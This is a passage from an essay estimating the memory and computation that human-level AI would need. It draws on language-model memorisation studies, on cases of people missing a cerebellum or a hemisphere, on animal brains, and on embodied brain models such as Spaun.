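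Byrnes became less confident in his 10-gigabyte limit after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At a megabyte per book, that is 9 gigabytes. Byrnes thinks 9 gigabytes of ordinary English text would compress to about 3, but Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress. In June 2024 Byrnes wrote that the limit felt "pretty shaky" and that he was more comfortable with 100 gigabytes.

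The new figure is a safety margin rather than a measurement, since even 9 gigabytes would fit within the old one. Peek's memory is also better evidence of what a brain can hold than of what a human-level system needs, because most people meet the human-level standard without memorising a single book. The commenter who raised the case added that Peek seemed to draw few connections between the things he had read.

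### Whether it fits on one card

At 1,000 gigabytes per second, the RTX 4090 could read 10 gigabytes of knowledge a hundred times a second, but 100 gigabytes only ten times. That might still be enough, because the card could read all 100 gigabytes three times per thought if a thought takes 0.3 seconds, as Byrnes guesses.

100 gigabytes is about four times the card's memory. Five cards could hold it, and if each read only its own fifth, together they could read the whole store 50 times a second. The higher estimate therefore counts against the claim about a single card, but the system would not need a data centre.

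A machine may not need to read everything it stores for each thought either. Byrnes imagines Alice asking Bob whether a painting reminds him of anything. It doesn't, until she mentions a drawing she made of him in eighth grade, and then he sees the likeness at once. If Bob's brain checked every memory several times a second, it would have found the drawing without her help. Byrnes concludes that most of what people know lies dormant until another thought triggers it. A computer could keep dormant knowledge in its main memory or on its disk, which are slower than the graphics card's memory but much larger. Byrnes left his 75% estimate for a gaming PC unchanged after raising the limit to 100 gigabytes, saying he had already allowed for errors of that size.

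He may have been too quick to dismiss working data, the temporary values a system needs while it thinks. He argues that these take up little room because the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons, so a machine could record something about each one's recent activity. But even one byte per neuron comes to 20 gigabytes, which is twice his original estimate for everything a person knows and would nearly fill the card. The program can avoid this only by not keeping a record for each neuron, and he expects that a well-written one wouldn't keep them.

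### How many parameters that takes

A trained network uses only part of the space its parameters take up, so storing a gigabyte of knowledge takes more than a gigabyte of parameters. Two groups have measured how large that part is by training networks on invented data whose information content they could calculate exactly.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of fictional people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Specifying one of 200 possible birthplaces takes about 7.6 bits. The employer determined the place of work, so only the other five facts added information, about 47 bits per person besides the name. The researchers trained networks of many sizes on up to 20 million such people and calculated the fewest bits each network must have stored to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did.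 After training on each fact about 1,000 times, a network held about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of its size and design.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. They measured how much the trained network shortened a description of the strings. The reduction grew with the number of strings until the network was full, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They regard this as a lower limit, since training isn't guaranteed to find the best settings. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from 3.5 to 3.8.

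Some later tests gave lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar experiment on random data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an existing model. It notes that the true capacity may be higher. The table uses 2 and 3.6 bits, but capacity per parameter depends on the kind of network and how it was trained.

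| Estimate | Size | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 125 megabytes | 500 million | 280 million |
| Byrnes, original | 10 gigabytes | 40 billion | 22 billion |
| Byrnes, revised | 100 gigabytes | 400 billion | 220 billion |
| 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits | 59 terabytes | 235 trillion | 130 trillion |

Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 lost no knowledge, while using 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 8 bits per parameter, a present-day network with 10 gigabytes of knowledge would need 40 billion parameters and fill 40 gigabytes, too much for an RTX 4090. A network with 100 gigabytes of knowledge would fill 400 gigabytes.

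How much the fourfold overhead weakens Byrnes's 10-gigabyte estimate depends on what that figure means. If it is incompressible information, as he calls it, the overhead applies. But he derived it from the size of a compressed copy of GPT-3, so it may already include much of the overhead. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could hold at most 44 gigabytes of knowledge, less than half of the 100 gigabytes he started from.

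Real training conditions are also less favourable than those in these experiments. When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, a network stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, a network stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk, though labelling the useful text by its source recovered most of the loss. A network trained on ordinary web pages may well need several times more parameters than the table suggests.

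### Why a learner may need spare room

All these conversions assume that a system needs room only for what it ends up knowing. But human-level intelligence includes the ability to keep learning, which may require far more capacity than the resulting knowledge takes up.

Some of the brain's spare capacity probably makes up for weaknesses that a chip doesn't have. Synapses fail and neurons die, so the brain has to keep the same information in several places. The brain also can't easily move information around. Byrnes suggests that if a thousand calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses to store it. The visual cortex contains hundreds of thousands of small patches, each responsible for its own part of the scene, and he thinks each patch has to learn edge detection separately. An artificial network can learn edge detection once and apply the same parameters everywhere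 in the image. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the cortex, and he has no equally clear explanation for the rest.

Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, studied memory in synapses that can take only a few strengths. New memories overwrite old ones in such synapses, so a system that has to remember for decades needs enough synapses to slow the loss. A machine whose parameters have limited precision could have a similar problem if it kept learning for years.

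Byrnes came to think the most important reason is that a learner has to consider many possibilities at once. Someone trying to understand a new colleague might have dozens of half-formed theories about her, nearly all of them wrong. The brain can't know in advance which one the evidence will support, so it has to keep some record of each. On this view, a small part of the cortex holds what a person believes, and the rest keeps track of a huge number of unlikely alternatives. This would explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start, since the failed alternatives can be discarded after training.

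But spare capacity doesn't always help. When Morris and colleagues trained their networks on small collections of real text, the networks memorised individual passages. They began to pick up general patterns only when there was more text than they could memorise. One explanation is that a full network has to save space by using the same parameters for what different passages have in common. People get much less text than language models do, so a brain with a vast capacity must have some other way of learning general lessons from so little.

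A machine that matched a person would have to keep learning, as adults do, so it couldn't discard the alternatives to its current beliefs. Byrnes accepts this but expects the large store of alternatives to matter for less than 1% of the spikes passing through synapses, because he thinks the cortex changes its connections only when something unexpected happens. The rest of the time, a machine could work from a small, compressed copy of its current beliefs. If he is right, the alternatives could sit in slow, cheap memory. If a learner has to update them constantly, he concedes that memory bandwidth could be a huge constraint.

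### Whether compact storage costs more computation

Cannell objects to the 10-gigabyte figure for a more basic reason. He accepts that the information in a brain might compress to much less than its synapses could hold, but argues that a compressed system needs more computation to use that information.

One of Cannell's examples is a neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene. The network is very small for what it contains, but a program has to run all of it to recover a single point. A table of points takes up far more space, but the program can find the right entry in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain resembles the table. He thinks its language areas do much the same computations as a language model but spread them over many more connections and use only a few of those connections at a time.

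If this is right, Byrnes can't combine the storage needs of a compressed mind with the computing needs of an uncompressed one. His upper estimate for the brain's computing would use all of the card's capacity, so any extra computing for a compressed mind would have to come from the savings he hopes to get through better programming.

Byrnes replied that if the brain used its extra synapses to save computation, it should get far more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. By his rough comparison, the brain gets about a tenth as much. That comparison is too uncertain to settle whether the brain uses its extra synapses this way.

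Allen-Zhu and Li measured this trade-off in mixture-of-experts models, in which only some groups of parameters are active for each token. Models with 32 groups used just 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet held only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size. To store the same knowledge as an ordinary model, such a model needs about 30% more parameters but uses roughly a ninth as many for each token. This supports Cannell's general point that extra storage can save computation, and suggests that a modest amount of extra storage can save a lot. A machine might therefore get much of the benefit with far fewer than the brain's 10^14 connections. The test covered only the recall of facts, though, and reasoning may be harder to divide among groups of parameters.

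The same trade-off complicates Byrnes's question about what the extra gigabytes could contain. The commenter who objected to the GPT-3 comparison suggested that a brain might store the results of work done in advance, such as how pairs of things it knows are related. These results would be like the index of a book, which contains nothing that isn't already in the text but saves the reader from searching every page. They would not count as new information by Byrnes's definition, but they could still take up most of the space in a system that has to think at human speed.

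### What notes and search could replace

A machine doesn't need to hold all the knowledge it uses in its parameters, just as people don't keep everything they use in their heads. Rarely needed facts are the obvious ones to store elsewhere, because networks store them inefficiently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take a network of about a trillion parameters. An ordinary hard disk can hold a compressed copy of the database, and a program can look up any entry in a fraction of a second.

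A machine could also keep some of its skills on disk. One commenter suggested building a system from many specialised networks and loading only those needed for the current task. A fast drive could refill the card's 24 gigabytes in several seconds, so the system would pause when it changed tasks, as a person might.

A system that can look things up still needs enough knowledge to understand the question, realise that something is missing, and make sense of what it finds. Bob could have missed the likeness even with his old school drawings in a folder on his desk, because nothing in the painting prompted him to open it. The system also needs skills that reference material alone can't provide, such as a surgeon's.

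Letting the system look things up would hardly reduce Byrnes's original estimate of 10 gigabytes, because by his accounting only about 1 gigabyte of it is the sort of knowledge that people write down. The rest belongs to the parts of the cortex that handle sight, hearing, movement and so on. He raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes because of a man who memorised thousands of books. Lookup could do more to reduce that figure, since a machine can keep the books on a disk.

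## What small, damaged and animal brains show

Some people are missing much of their brain because it never grew, disease destroyed it, or surgeons removed it. If they can still do what other people do, human-level intelligence does not require a full-sized brain.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) asks how many AI systems that might deserve moral consideration the world's chips could run in the coming decades. He suggests that Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s could be cut by an order of magnitude or more, to 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, because a person might function fairly well with a fairly small number of neurons, if they were the right ones. He points out that large parts of the brain keep the body going or deal with sensation and movement. He considers the cerebellum largely irrelevant to having a mind, and says that people born with a single hemisphere can function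 normally.

Shiller's standard is lower than human-level general intelligence. He scores systems on traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and a system can qualify without being intelligent. His reduction applies to the hardware needed to match human intelligence only if people with missing brain regions keep nearly the full range of human abilities.

### People born without a cerebellum

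Someone born without a cerebellum, a very rare condition called cerebellar agenesis, has about 17 billion neurons if the rest of their brain is normal. This is a fifth of the usual number, because the cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons.

Leck and Pickett (2021), in *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis*, describe two people who reached middle or old age before scans showed that they had no cerebellum. One was a 55-year-old accountant who went to her doctors about back pain. Doctors had diagnosed her with cerebral palsy when she was two, because she was developing slowly and moved poorly, and she had broken bones in falls throughout her life. The other was a 70-year-old retired mechanic. His speech was badly slurred, he had always had trouble with his balance, and his mother had taken him out of school after the fifth grade. Leck and Pickett give no test scores, but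 an accountant's work is hard to do without a good deal of abstract thought.

Such cases are easy to exaggerate. A man known as H.C. died in London in 1939 at 76, and a dissection showed only a small nodule in place of his cerebellum. Anatomists passed down the story that he had moved normally. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein dismissed it as a medical myth because he found no evidence of what H.C. could do. Boyd (2010), in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, replied with rediscovered records, including a death certificate listing H.C. as a manual labourer. A neurologist who examined him in hospital had described "a simple man" with slow, slurred speech, a fair memory and limited general knowledge. By then H.C. was in his late sixties and had dementia, so the notes are a poor guide to his mind in his working years. Boyd concluded that people can hold a job and live independently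 without a cerebellum, but that their intellectual and fine motor skills may often be outside the normal range.

In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) call the idea that a person can lack a cerebellum and be unimpaired a "neuromyth". They write that every well-studied case showed evidence of both motor and cognitive problems, such as late speech, low intelligence or poor results at school. The two adults in *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) fit this description. A 26-year-old woman had a mild intellectual disability, and a 61-year-old man had a moderate one.

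Other published cases are milder. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) surveys cases including a 22-year-old man who had trouble with movement but typical mental development, and a 58-year-old woman who had almost no cerebellum and no intellectual disability. Some of the disagreement between cases must come from how closely doctors examined the patients, and some comes from other brain damage. The paper's own patient, a girl, had a mild intellectual impairment at five and had declined further by 15. Her cortex was also malformed and part of her cerebellum was present, so we can't tell how much of her difficulty came from the missing cerebellar tissue.

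Several of these people developed slowly and partly caught up. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) reports on a man of 48 whose severe delays in childhood and adolescence eased over the years. Fiez and Stoodley, who edited a journal issue on the cerebellum and language, suggest that this may be because the cerebellum helps the cortex learn, using errors to correct its predictions after only a few attempts. Most of the support for their idea comes from studies of movement. If they are right, a system that left out the cerebellum's work would learn more slowly, even if it reached much the same abilities in the end, and this would matter for a machine that has to learn at about human speed.

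### People with one working hemisphere

Surgeons treat some severe epilepsies by removing one cerebral hemisphere (hemispherectomy) or by cutting its connections to the rest of the brain (hemispherotomy). Either operation leaves the patient with a working cortex of roughly 8 billion neurons, about half the usual number.

How well patients do depends heavily on the disease that made the operation necessary. In hemimegalencephaly, one hemisphere grows abnormally large before birth. *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly* cites earlier studies in which 70% to 92% of patients had a moderate or severe intellectual disability long after surgery. Patients do better after surgery for Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation that usually attacks one hemisphere of a child who had been developing normally. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen’s encephalitis*, a 2026 review, cites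 a study of 44 patients in which 64% had stable cognitive function after the operation. Stable function can still be impaired, since the disease has often done harm before surgery.

The same review cites a series of six children who all recovered a normal verbal IQ, but it counts anything above 70 as normal. The average IQ is 100, and only about 2% of people score below 70. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes what are apparently the same six children in more detail. Between the ages of four and eight, they lost the use of the left hemisphere, which handles language in most people. Their verbal comprehension scores took 3 to 8.3 years to return to normal. They remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and listing words of a given kind.

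In another series, *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, six patients (26%) were too cognitively impaired to take part in ordinary social life. The others could attend a normal school or one adapted to their physical disability, and two completed university. The surgeons had no test scores from before and after the operation to compare. Studies that do test patients carefully tend to leave out the most severely affected. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* started with 34 hemispherotomy patients and excluded nine because they couldn't complete the brain scans.

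The two graduates matter more than the averages for the hardware question, because if half a cortex was enough for them, it can be enough, however badly other patients fared. The poor results are also weaker evidence about the amount of tissue needed than they seem, because two of the six impaired patients had more wrong with them than a missing hemisphere. One had epilepsy because of a severe head injury, and the other had spent ten years with uncontrolled seizures and a malformed cortex.

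However, a child who has the operation at eight has already spent eight years learning with two hemispheres, although one may have been failing. These patients are therefore better evidence of how much tissue can support a human mind than of how much is needed to develop one.

### Why losing neurons saves less than it seems

Subtracting the cerebellum and half the cortex cuts the brain's neurons from 86 billion to 8 billion, a factor of about eleven, which is close to Shiller's order of magnitude. The reduction in synapses is much smaller.

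The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but probably only a few per cent of the brain's 10^14 synapses. Nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells that receive only about four inputs each, or around 3 × 10^11 across all 69 billion. They send their signals mainly to the roughly 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells, which have perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 inputs each and so add at most 6 × 10^12. The table uses 5% of synapses for the cerebellum and another 5%, which is a guess, for everything else outside the cortex.

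| What is left | Neurons | Synapses | Known in living people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Yes |
| All but the cerebellum | 17 billion | 95 trillion | Yes, in cerebellar agenesis |
| All but half the cortex | 78 billion | 55 trillion | Yes, after surgery |
| The cortex alone | 16 billion | 90 trillion | No |
| Half the cortex alone | 8 billion | 45 trillion | No |

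Carlsmith's main estimate counts spikes passing through synapses. If it scales with the number of synapses, half a cortex lowers it only from 10^15 FLOP/s to about 4.5 × 10^14. His separate estimate for computing when each neuron fires scales with the number of neurons, and with Izhikevich's model it would fall from about 10^15 to about 10^14. Shiller's tenfold saving is therefore right for the firing computation but about five times too large for the synapses. To cut the synapses tenfold, a person would have to manage with a ninth of a cortex, and reaching the lower figure of 10^13 FLOP/s would require managing with a ninetieth.

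Memory follows the synapses too, so the 59 terabytes that a whole brain's synapses might hold would fall only to about 26.

The table also shows no case of someone managing without both a hemisphere and the cerebellum. The university graduates with one working hemisphere still had a cerebellum, and so had around 78 billion neurons. The accountant had no cerebellum, but she had both hemispheres, which may have taken over some of its work. Adding the two reductions in neuron count together assumes that the graduates did not rely on the cerebellum and that the accountant did not rely on her second hemisphere. This seems doubtful for coordination and speech, at least, because the cortex and the cerebellum normally handle them together.

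### Thin brains and small heads

Hydrocephalus has produced much more dramatic claims. Fluid builds up in the ventricles, the hollow chambers inside the brain, and presses the surrounding tissue outwards against the skull. In 1980 *Science* reported on John Lorber, a paediatrician in Sheffield who had scanned several hundred people with the condition. One was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said the student had about a millimetre of tissue between the ventricles and the surface of the brain, where 4.5 centimetres is normal. He couldn't say whether the brain weighed 50 grams or 150, but he was sure it weighed far less than the usual 1.5 kilograms.

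Lorber estimated from early CT scans that the student's brain weighed between a thirtieth and a tenth as much as a normal one. These scans show a thin layer of tissue next to bone poorly, and critics complained that he had not published the detailed measurements. Nobody weighed the brain or counted its cells. If the estimate were right, the case would be far stronger evidence for a lean architecture than anything from surgery.

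Even an accurate thickness would not give the number of neurons. Most of the usual 4.5 centimetres is white matter, the wiring beneath the cortex, and the cortex is only 2 to 4 millimetres thick. When fluid builds up slowly in infancy, the wiring can stretch and thin while many of the cell bodies survive. The head may also grow, so a thin layer can cover a large area. These points don't explain how the layer could hold a normal number of neurons if it was only a millimetre thick. Spread over the inside of a skull with a radius of 8 centimetres, it would have a volume of about 80 cubic centimetres, compared with around 500 for a normal cortex, so the neurons would have to fit into about a sixth of the usual space. Either the student had lost a large share of his cortical neurons or the layer was thicker than Lorber thought, and we can't tell which from the scans.

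A better documented but less impressive case is that of a 44-year-old French civil servant, whom Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described in *The Lancet* in 2007. He had come to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. Doctors had treated him for hydrocephalus as a baby, and his scans showed enormous ventricles with a thin rim of brain around them. He was married with two children. His IQ was 75, which is lower than about 95% of people's, with 84 on the verbal part and 70 on the part that uses puzzles and shapes. He led an ordinary life, but his case is weak evidence that so thin a brain can do everything a typical one does, and his scans don't give a neuron count.

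Small heads avoid this problem because their brain tissue isn't squeezed. The novelist Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, had a brain that weighed about 1,017 grams when he died at 80, roughly three-quarters of the average for a man. The lightest healthy adult brain listed by Guinness World Records weighed 680 grams and belonged to Daniel Lyon, who died in 1907, before intelligence tests were in common use. If his neurons were as densely packed as other people's, he had about half the usual number.

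Large studies of children are less encouraging. Helen Dolk reported in 1991 on an American study in which doctors measured children's heads in the first year of life and tested their IQ at seven. Among children whose heads were between two and three standard deviations below average, about a tenth had an IQ of 70 or less. Among those with even smaller heads, about half did. The rest scored higher, so a very small head is compatible with intelligence in the normal range. However, a one-year-old boy's head that is three standard deviations below average still measures about 42 centimetres around, compared with an average of 46. If the shape is the same, it has about three-quarters of the average volume.

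### Brain size and test scores

In people without a disorder, brain size is only weakly related to IQ. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 among 13,608 volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large health study. A correlation of 0.2 means that volume accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores.

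The correlation between brain size and intelligence in healthy volunteers doesn't show that people could lose most of their brain without much harm, because practically nobody in these samples has a very small brain. With a correlation of 0.2, someone whose brain is one standard deviation smaller than average, or about 10%, would be expected to score 3 points lower. Extending the line to a brain half the normal size, five standard deviations below average, gives a loss of only 15 points. But if abilities collapsed below, say, 600 cubic centimetres, the correlation in these samples would be the same.

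The correlation between brain volume and intelligence is evidence against the idea that every neuron is essential. Healthy people's brains differ in volume by several hundred cubic centimetres, and people at the lower end can be as intelligent as those at the upper end. So within that range, other factors, such as how the tissue is connected or what a person has learned, matter much more than volume.

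### What other species can do with fewer neurons

Birds show how little brain tissue some impressive abilities need. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds pack them far more densely than most mammals do. A raven's brain weighs around 14 grams and has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part that corresponds most closely to the mammalian cortex. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion in its pallium. In experiments published in 2017, ravens picked out a tool and kept it for a box they could open only later. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues found that young ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of a set of tests designed for apes.

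A raven has about a thirteenth as many neurons in its pallium as a person has in the cortex. It can plan ahead and solve new problems, but it can't hold a conversation or learn arithmetic from a book. Ravens are therefore good evidence that some components of intelligence need relatively few neurons, but not that the whole human range does. The same applies to Shiller's suggestion of a mouse as a guide to simpler minds. His estimate falls to about 10^12 FLOP/s for a mouse's 70 million neurons, but a system with a mouse's abilities would not be human-level.

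More neurons don't guarantee more intelligence either. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, but nearly all are in its cerebellum and only 5.6 billion are in its cortex. People have more cortical neurons than elephants but fewer than the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin with an estimated 37 billion. Since pilot whales don't appear to be more intelligent than people, intelligence probably also depends on what the neurons do.

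Chimpanzees are the most useful comparison because their brains are built so much like ours. Estimates for the chimpanzee cortex range from about 6 to 8 billion neurons, between a third and a half of the human number. People with one working hemisphere also have about 8 billion cortical neurons, and some of them have finished university. A brain can therefore have about as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee's and still do things that no chimpanzee can. This counts against the view that human reasoning came mostly from enlarging an ape's brain, which would make a chimpanzee-sized brain of this design too small. The difference in ability must lie partly in how human brains develop and connect, and in the years people spend learning from one another.

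This comparison needs some caution because the chimpanzee figures are rough and human cortical neurons may have more synapses each. A patient's remaining hemisphere also grew from human genes, in a child surrounded by people who talk. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that 16 billion cortical neurons are the minimum.

Extinct human relatives with small brains might have provided better evidence. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 426 cubic centimetres, the size of a chimpanzee's. At the neuron density of a modern human brain, it would have held about 27 billion neurons. Archaeologists found stone tools in the same cave, and the first reports also said the species hunted dwarf elephants and used fire. Later work dated the traces of fire to no more than about 41,000 years ago, by which time modern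 humans had probably arrived.

*Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago, had a brain of between 465 and 610 cubic centimetres. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues claimed that it had buried its dead and carved marks into the walls of a cave. The journal's reviewers found the evidence inadequate, and other specialists argued that natural processes could have covered the bodies and made the marks. Even if Berger is right, this wouldn't show that *Homo naledi* could learn everything a modern person can, and its brain was still a third to half the size of ours.

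### How far the reductions go

Byrnes points out that people have evolved very little since science began, which is a good reason to expect that smaller designs are possible. But the patients can't show how much smaller those designs could be, because their brains evolved for the same purposes as everyone else's.

Children's recovery from brain damage also favours smaller designs. When a young child loses the left hemisphere, the right one can take over language while continuing its own work. A healthy right hemisphere must therefore have spare capacity, though these children's weaknesses in grammar and fluency suggest that this capacity is limited. Adults recover much less well from large strokes on the left side. So a small system would probably have to be trained at that size, since a large one couldn't be expected to work as before if half of it were deleted after training.

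These reductions are still much smaller than the boldest claims require. People without a cerebellum have a fifth of the usual neurons, and people with one working hemisphere have a little over half the usual synapses. Lorber's student might have had a tenth of a brain or less, but nobody has been able to confirm this. Byrnes hopes for up to a hundredfold reduction from better programming, and Yudkowsky's home computer would have to work with about 100,000 times fewer operations than even the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Even a thousandfold reduction would leave a person with 86 million neurons, not many more than a mouse has. No such person is known, but one was never likely to occur naturally, because illness and surgery remove whatever tissue is diseased, whereas an engineer could choose what to leave out.

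## How simple a virtual body and its senses could be

An engineer might first leave out the parts of the brain used for seeing, feeling and moving, because a system that exists only on a computer has no real limbs to control. It could instead have a virtual body, with simulated senses and limbs for acting in a simulated world, and this body could be much simpler than ours. How much this would shrink the system depends on what a body contributes to intelligence.

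### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some researchers think a mind can't develop without a body. Others make the stronger claim that even a mature mind can't work without one, and some deny both. If only development requires a body, engineers could train a system in a virtual world and then switch that world off. If a mature mind needs a body too, the hardware has to run the simulation for as long as it runs the system.

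Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They argue that an agent learns what its actions do, and which of them lead to reward or harm, by exploring a world that responds to it. They add that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. This second argument is weaker, because all the known examples can share a feature that intelligence doesn't require. For example, they all grew from a fertilised egg, and few people think that intelligence requires one.

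A 1963 experiment with kittens supports the point about exploring. Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one walked and the other rode in a basket. The two saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten's movements changed what it saw. Afterwards the passengers didn't put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they didn't avoid an apparent drop. They recovered after about two days of running free. Moving evidently helps an animal learn to guide its body by sight, but the experiment didn't test whether it also helps with reasoning.

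The case for needing a body throughout life rests on the claim that much thinking depends on things outside the head. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues repeat an example from the economist Herbert Simon, in which an ant crossing a beach follows a complicated path mainly because the sand is uneven. They also describe a judge, whose decisions depend on laws, precedents and the other people in court. If they are right, a fairly simple system could behave intelligently in rich surroundings.

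People can go on thinking after they lose nearly all control of their bodies. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby had a stroke at 43 that left him able to do little more than blink his left eye. He dictated a book by blinking to choose letters as someone read out the alphabet. He could still see and hear, and he had decades of ordinary life behind him, so his case shows only that a mature mind can manage with very little movement.

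The best argument that intelligence needs no body is that the brain receives only spikes, so if a body matters because of the information it provides, the same information could come from somewhere else. Fellous and colleagues note that language models seem to have an internal model of the world, even though their initial training used only text. They suggest that a body may turn simulated general intelligence into real general intelligence. A system meets the standard for human-level intelligence if it can learn and do everything a person can, whether we call its intelligence simulated or real.

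The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because Fellous and colleagues count simulated bodies as embodiment. By their definition, an embodied system senses its environment, acts on it, and keeps the same identity over time. A program that types commands into a computer and reads the results meets much of this definition, although it lacks a body with physical limits.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that an artificial agent needs more than sensors and limbs. In their view, living things cope with unfamiliar situations because the world can injure or kill them, which gives them a reason to understand it. An ordinary simulated agent technically has a body, but events in its world can't affect most of its workings. One alternative they suggest is an agent that must find a resource to keep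 its eyesight sharp. This would take almost no extra computing, since a program only needs to store a number for the agent's condition and blur its view as the number falls. The paper outlines a way to study the idea but doesn't present a working system.

An emulation of a particular person's brain might need a more realistic body. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether such an emulation would have to include the whole body or could be limited to the brain, or even to single regions such as the cortex. A copied brain's wiring already depends on certain signals, including hormones, that a generic body might not supply, whereas a system that learns in a plain body from the start would not depend on them.

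### A small brain with one eye and one arm

Spaun is the best worked example of a small brain-like system with a simple body. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012) describes its 2.5 million model neurons, which communicate by spikes and are arranged in areas that correspond to parts of the human brain. Its single eye sees pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and it gives all its answers by writing with a simulated arm that has realistic mass and inertia.

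When Spaun has to remember a list of digits, it receives each digit as a picture of 784 pixel values, which its visual areas compress into a pattern of about 50 numbers. It converts this into a pattern that stands for a concept, such as "two", combines that with a pattern for the digit's place in the list, and adds the result to its working memory. When a question mark appears, its model of the basal ganglia reroutes the signals so that working memory controls the arm. Spaun then extracts one digit at a time from memory and turns each into the forces needed to write it.

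Spaun does eight tasks with the same network. It copies handwriting, recognises digits, repeats lists, counts, and answers questions about the positions of items in a list. It can also learn which of three choices brings the most reward, work out a rule from examples, and complete number patterns like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test.

Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. Like people, it remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. It scored 88% on the number patterns, after an adjustment to make the scores comparable, and people average 89% on the equivalent puzzles. But those puzzles make up only five of the 36 in the full test, so this doesn't mean Spaun has a normal IQ.

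Choo (2012), in *faq item*, a message to the program's users, reported that the original version took about 2.5 hours to simulate one second on an eight-core computer, which is 9,000 times slower than real time, and needed at least 24 gigabytes of memory. A computer like that could do roughly 10^11 FLOP/s at its peak, so running the same program in real time would have taken about 10^15 FLOP/s, even with perfect scaling. Carlsmith thinks that is probably enough for an entire human brain, which has about 34,000 times as many neurons as the program simulated.

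Most of that computing demand came from the software and the type of computer. *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*, a thesis on running the model on specialised hardware, presents techniques that would let it run in real time. One cut the number of processor cores needed for a central part of the network to a twentieth. The first working version of a system can therefore use far more hardware than the system needs.

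Spaun can't learn completely new tasks, move its eye or shift its attention, and its knowledge covers little except the digits from 0 to 9. Eliasmith's group calculated its connection strengths in advance, and only the task with three choices changes any of them. So Spaun shows that a small system can reason a little through a very simple body, but it provides no evidence that such a system could develop its abilities through that body.

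*Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) describes a later version with about 6.6 million neurons that does 12 tasks. It can process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, adjust when an unfamiliar force pushes on its arm, and follow general instructions. In a talk, *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) gave a slightly lower count of 6.3 million neurons, with 20 billion connections, up from 7.5 billion in the original. He showed the new version finding the rule in a set of number pairs, answering a question about a list, and then applying the rule to its answer. It can also sort pictures into 1,000 categories, though not as well as the best networks without spikes.

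This version has about 1/14,000 as many neurons as a human brain and 1/5,000 as many connections. Its abilities are far below human, so it is not strong evidence for lean architectures. It works with a small vocabulary of symbols and combines operations that its designers built in.

### Worms, flies and rats in simulated bodies

Other researchers have given virtual bodies to models of real animals. The worm *C. elegans* is the easiest to start with because it has only 302 neurons. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues modelled 136 of them and connected them to a soft body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. They adjusted the network to match recordings from real worms, and the virtual worm moved towards food in a zigzag, as real ones do.

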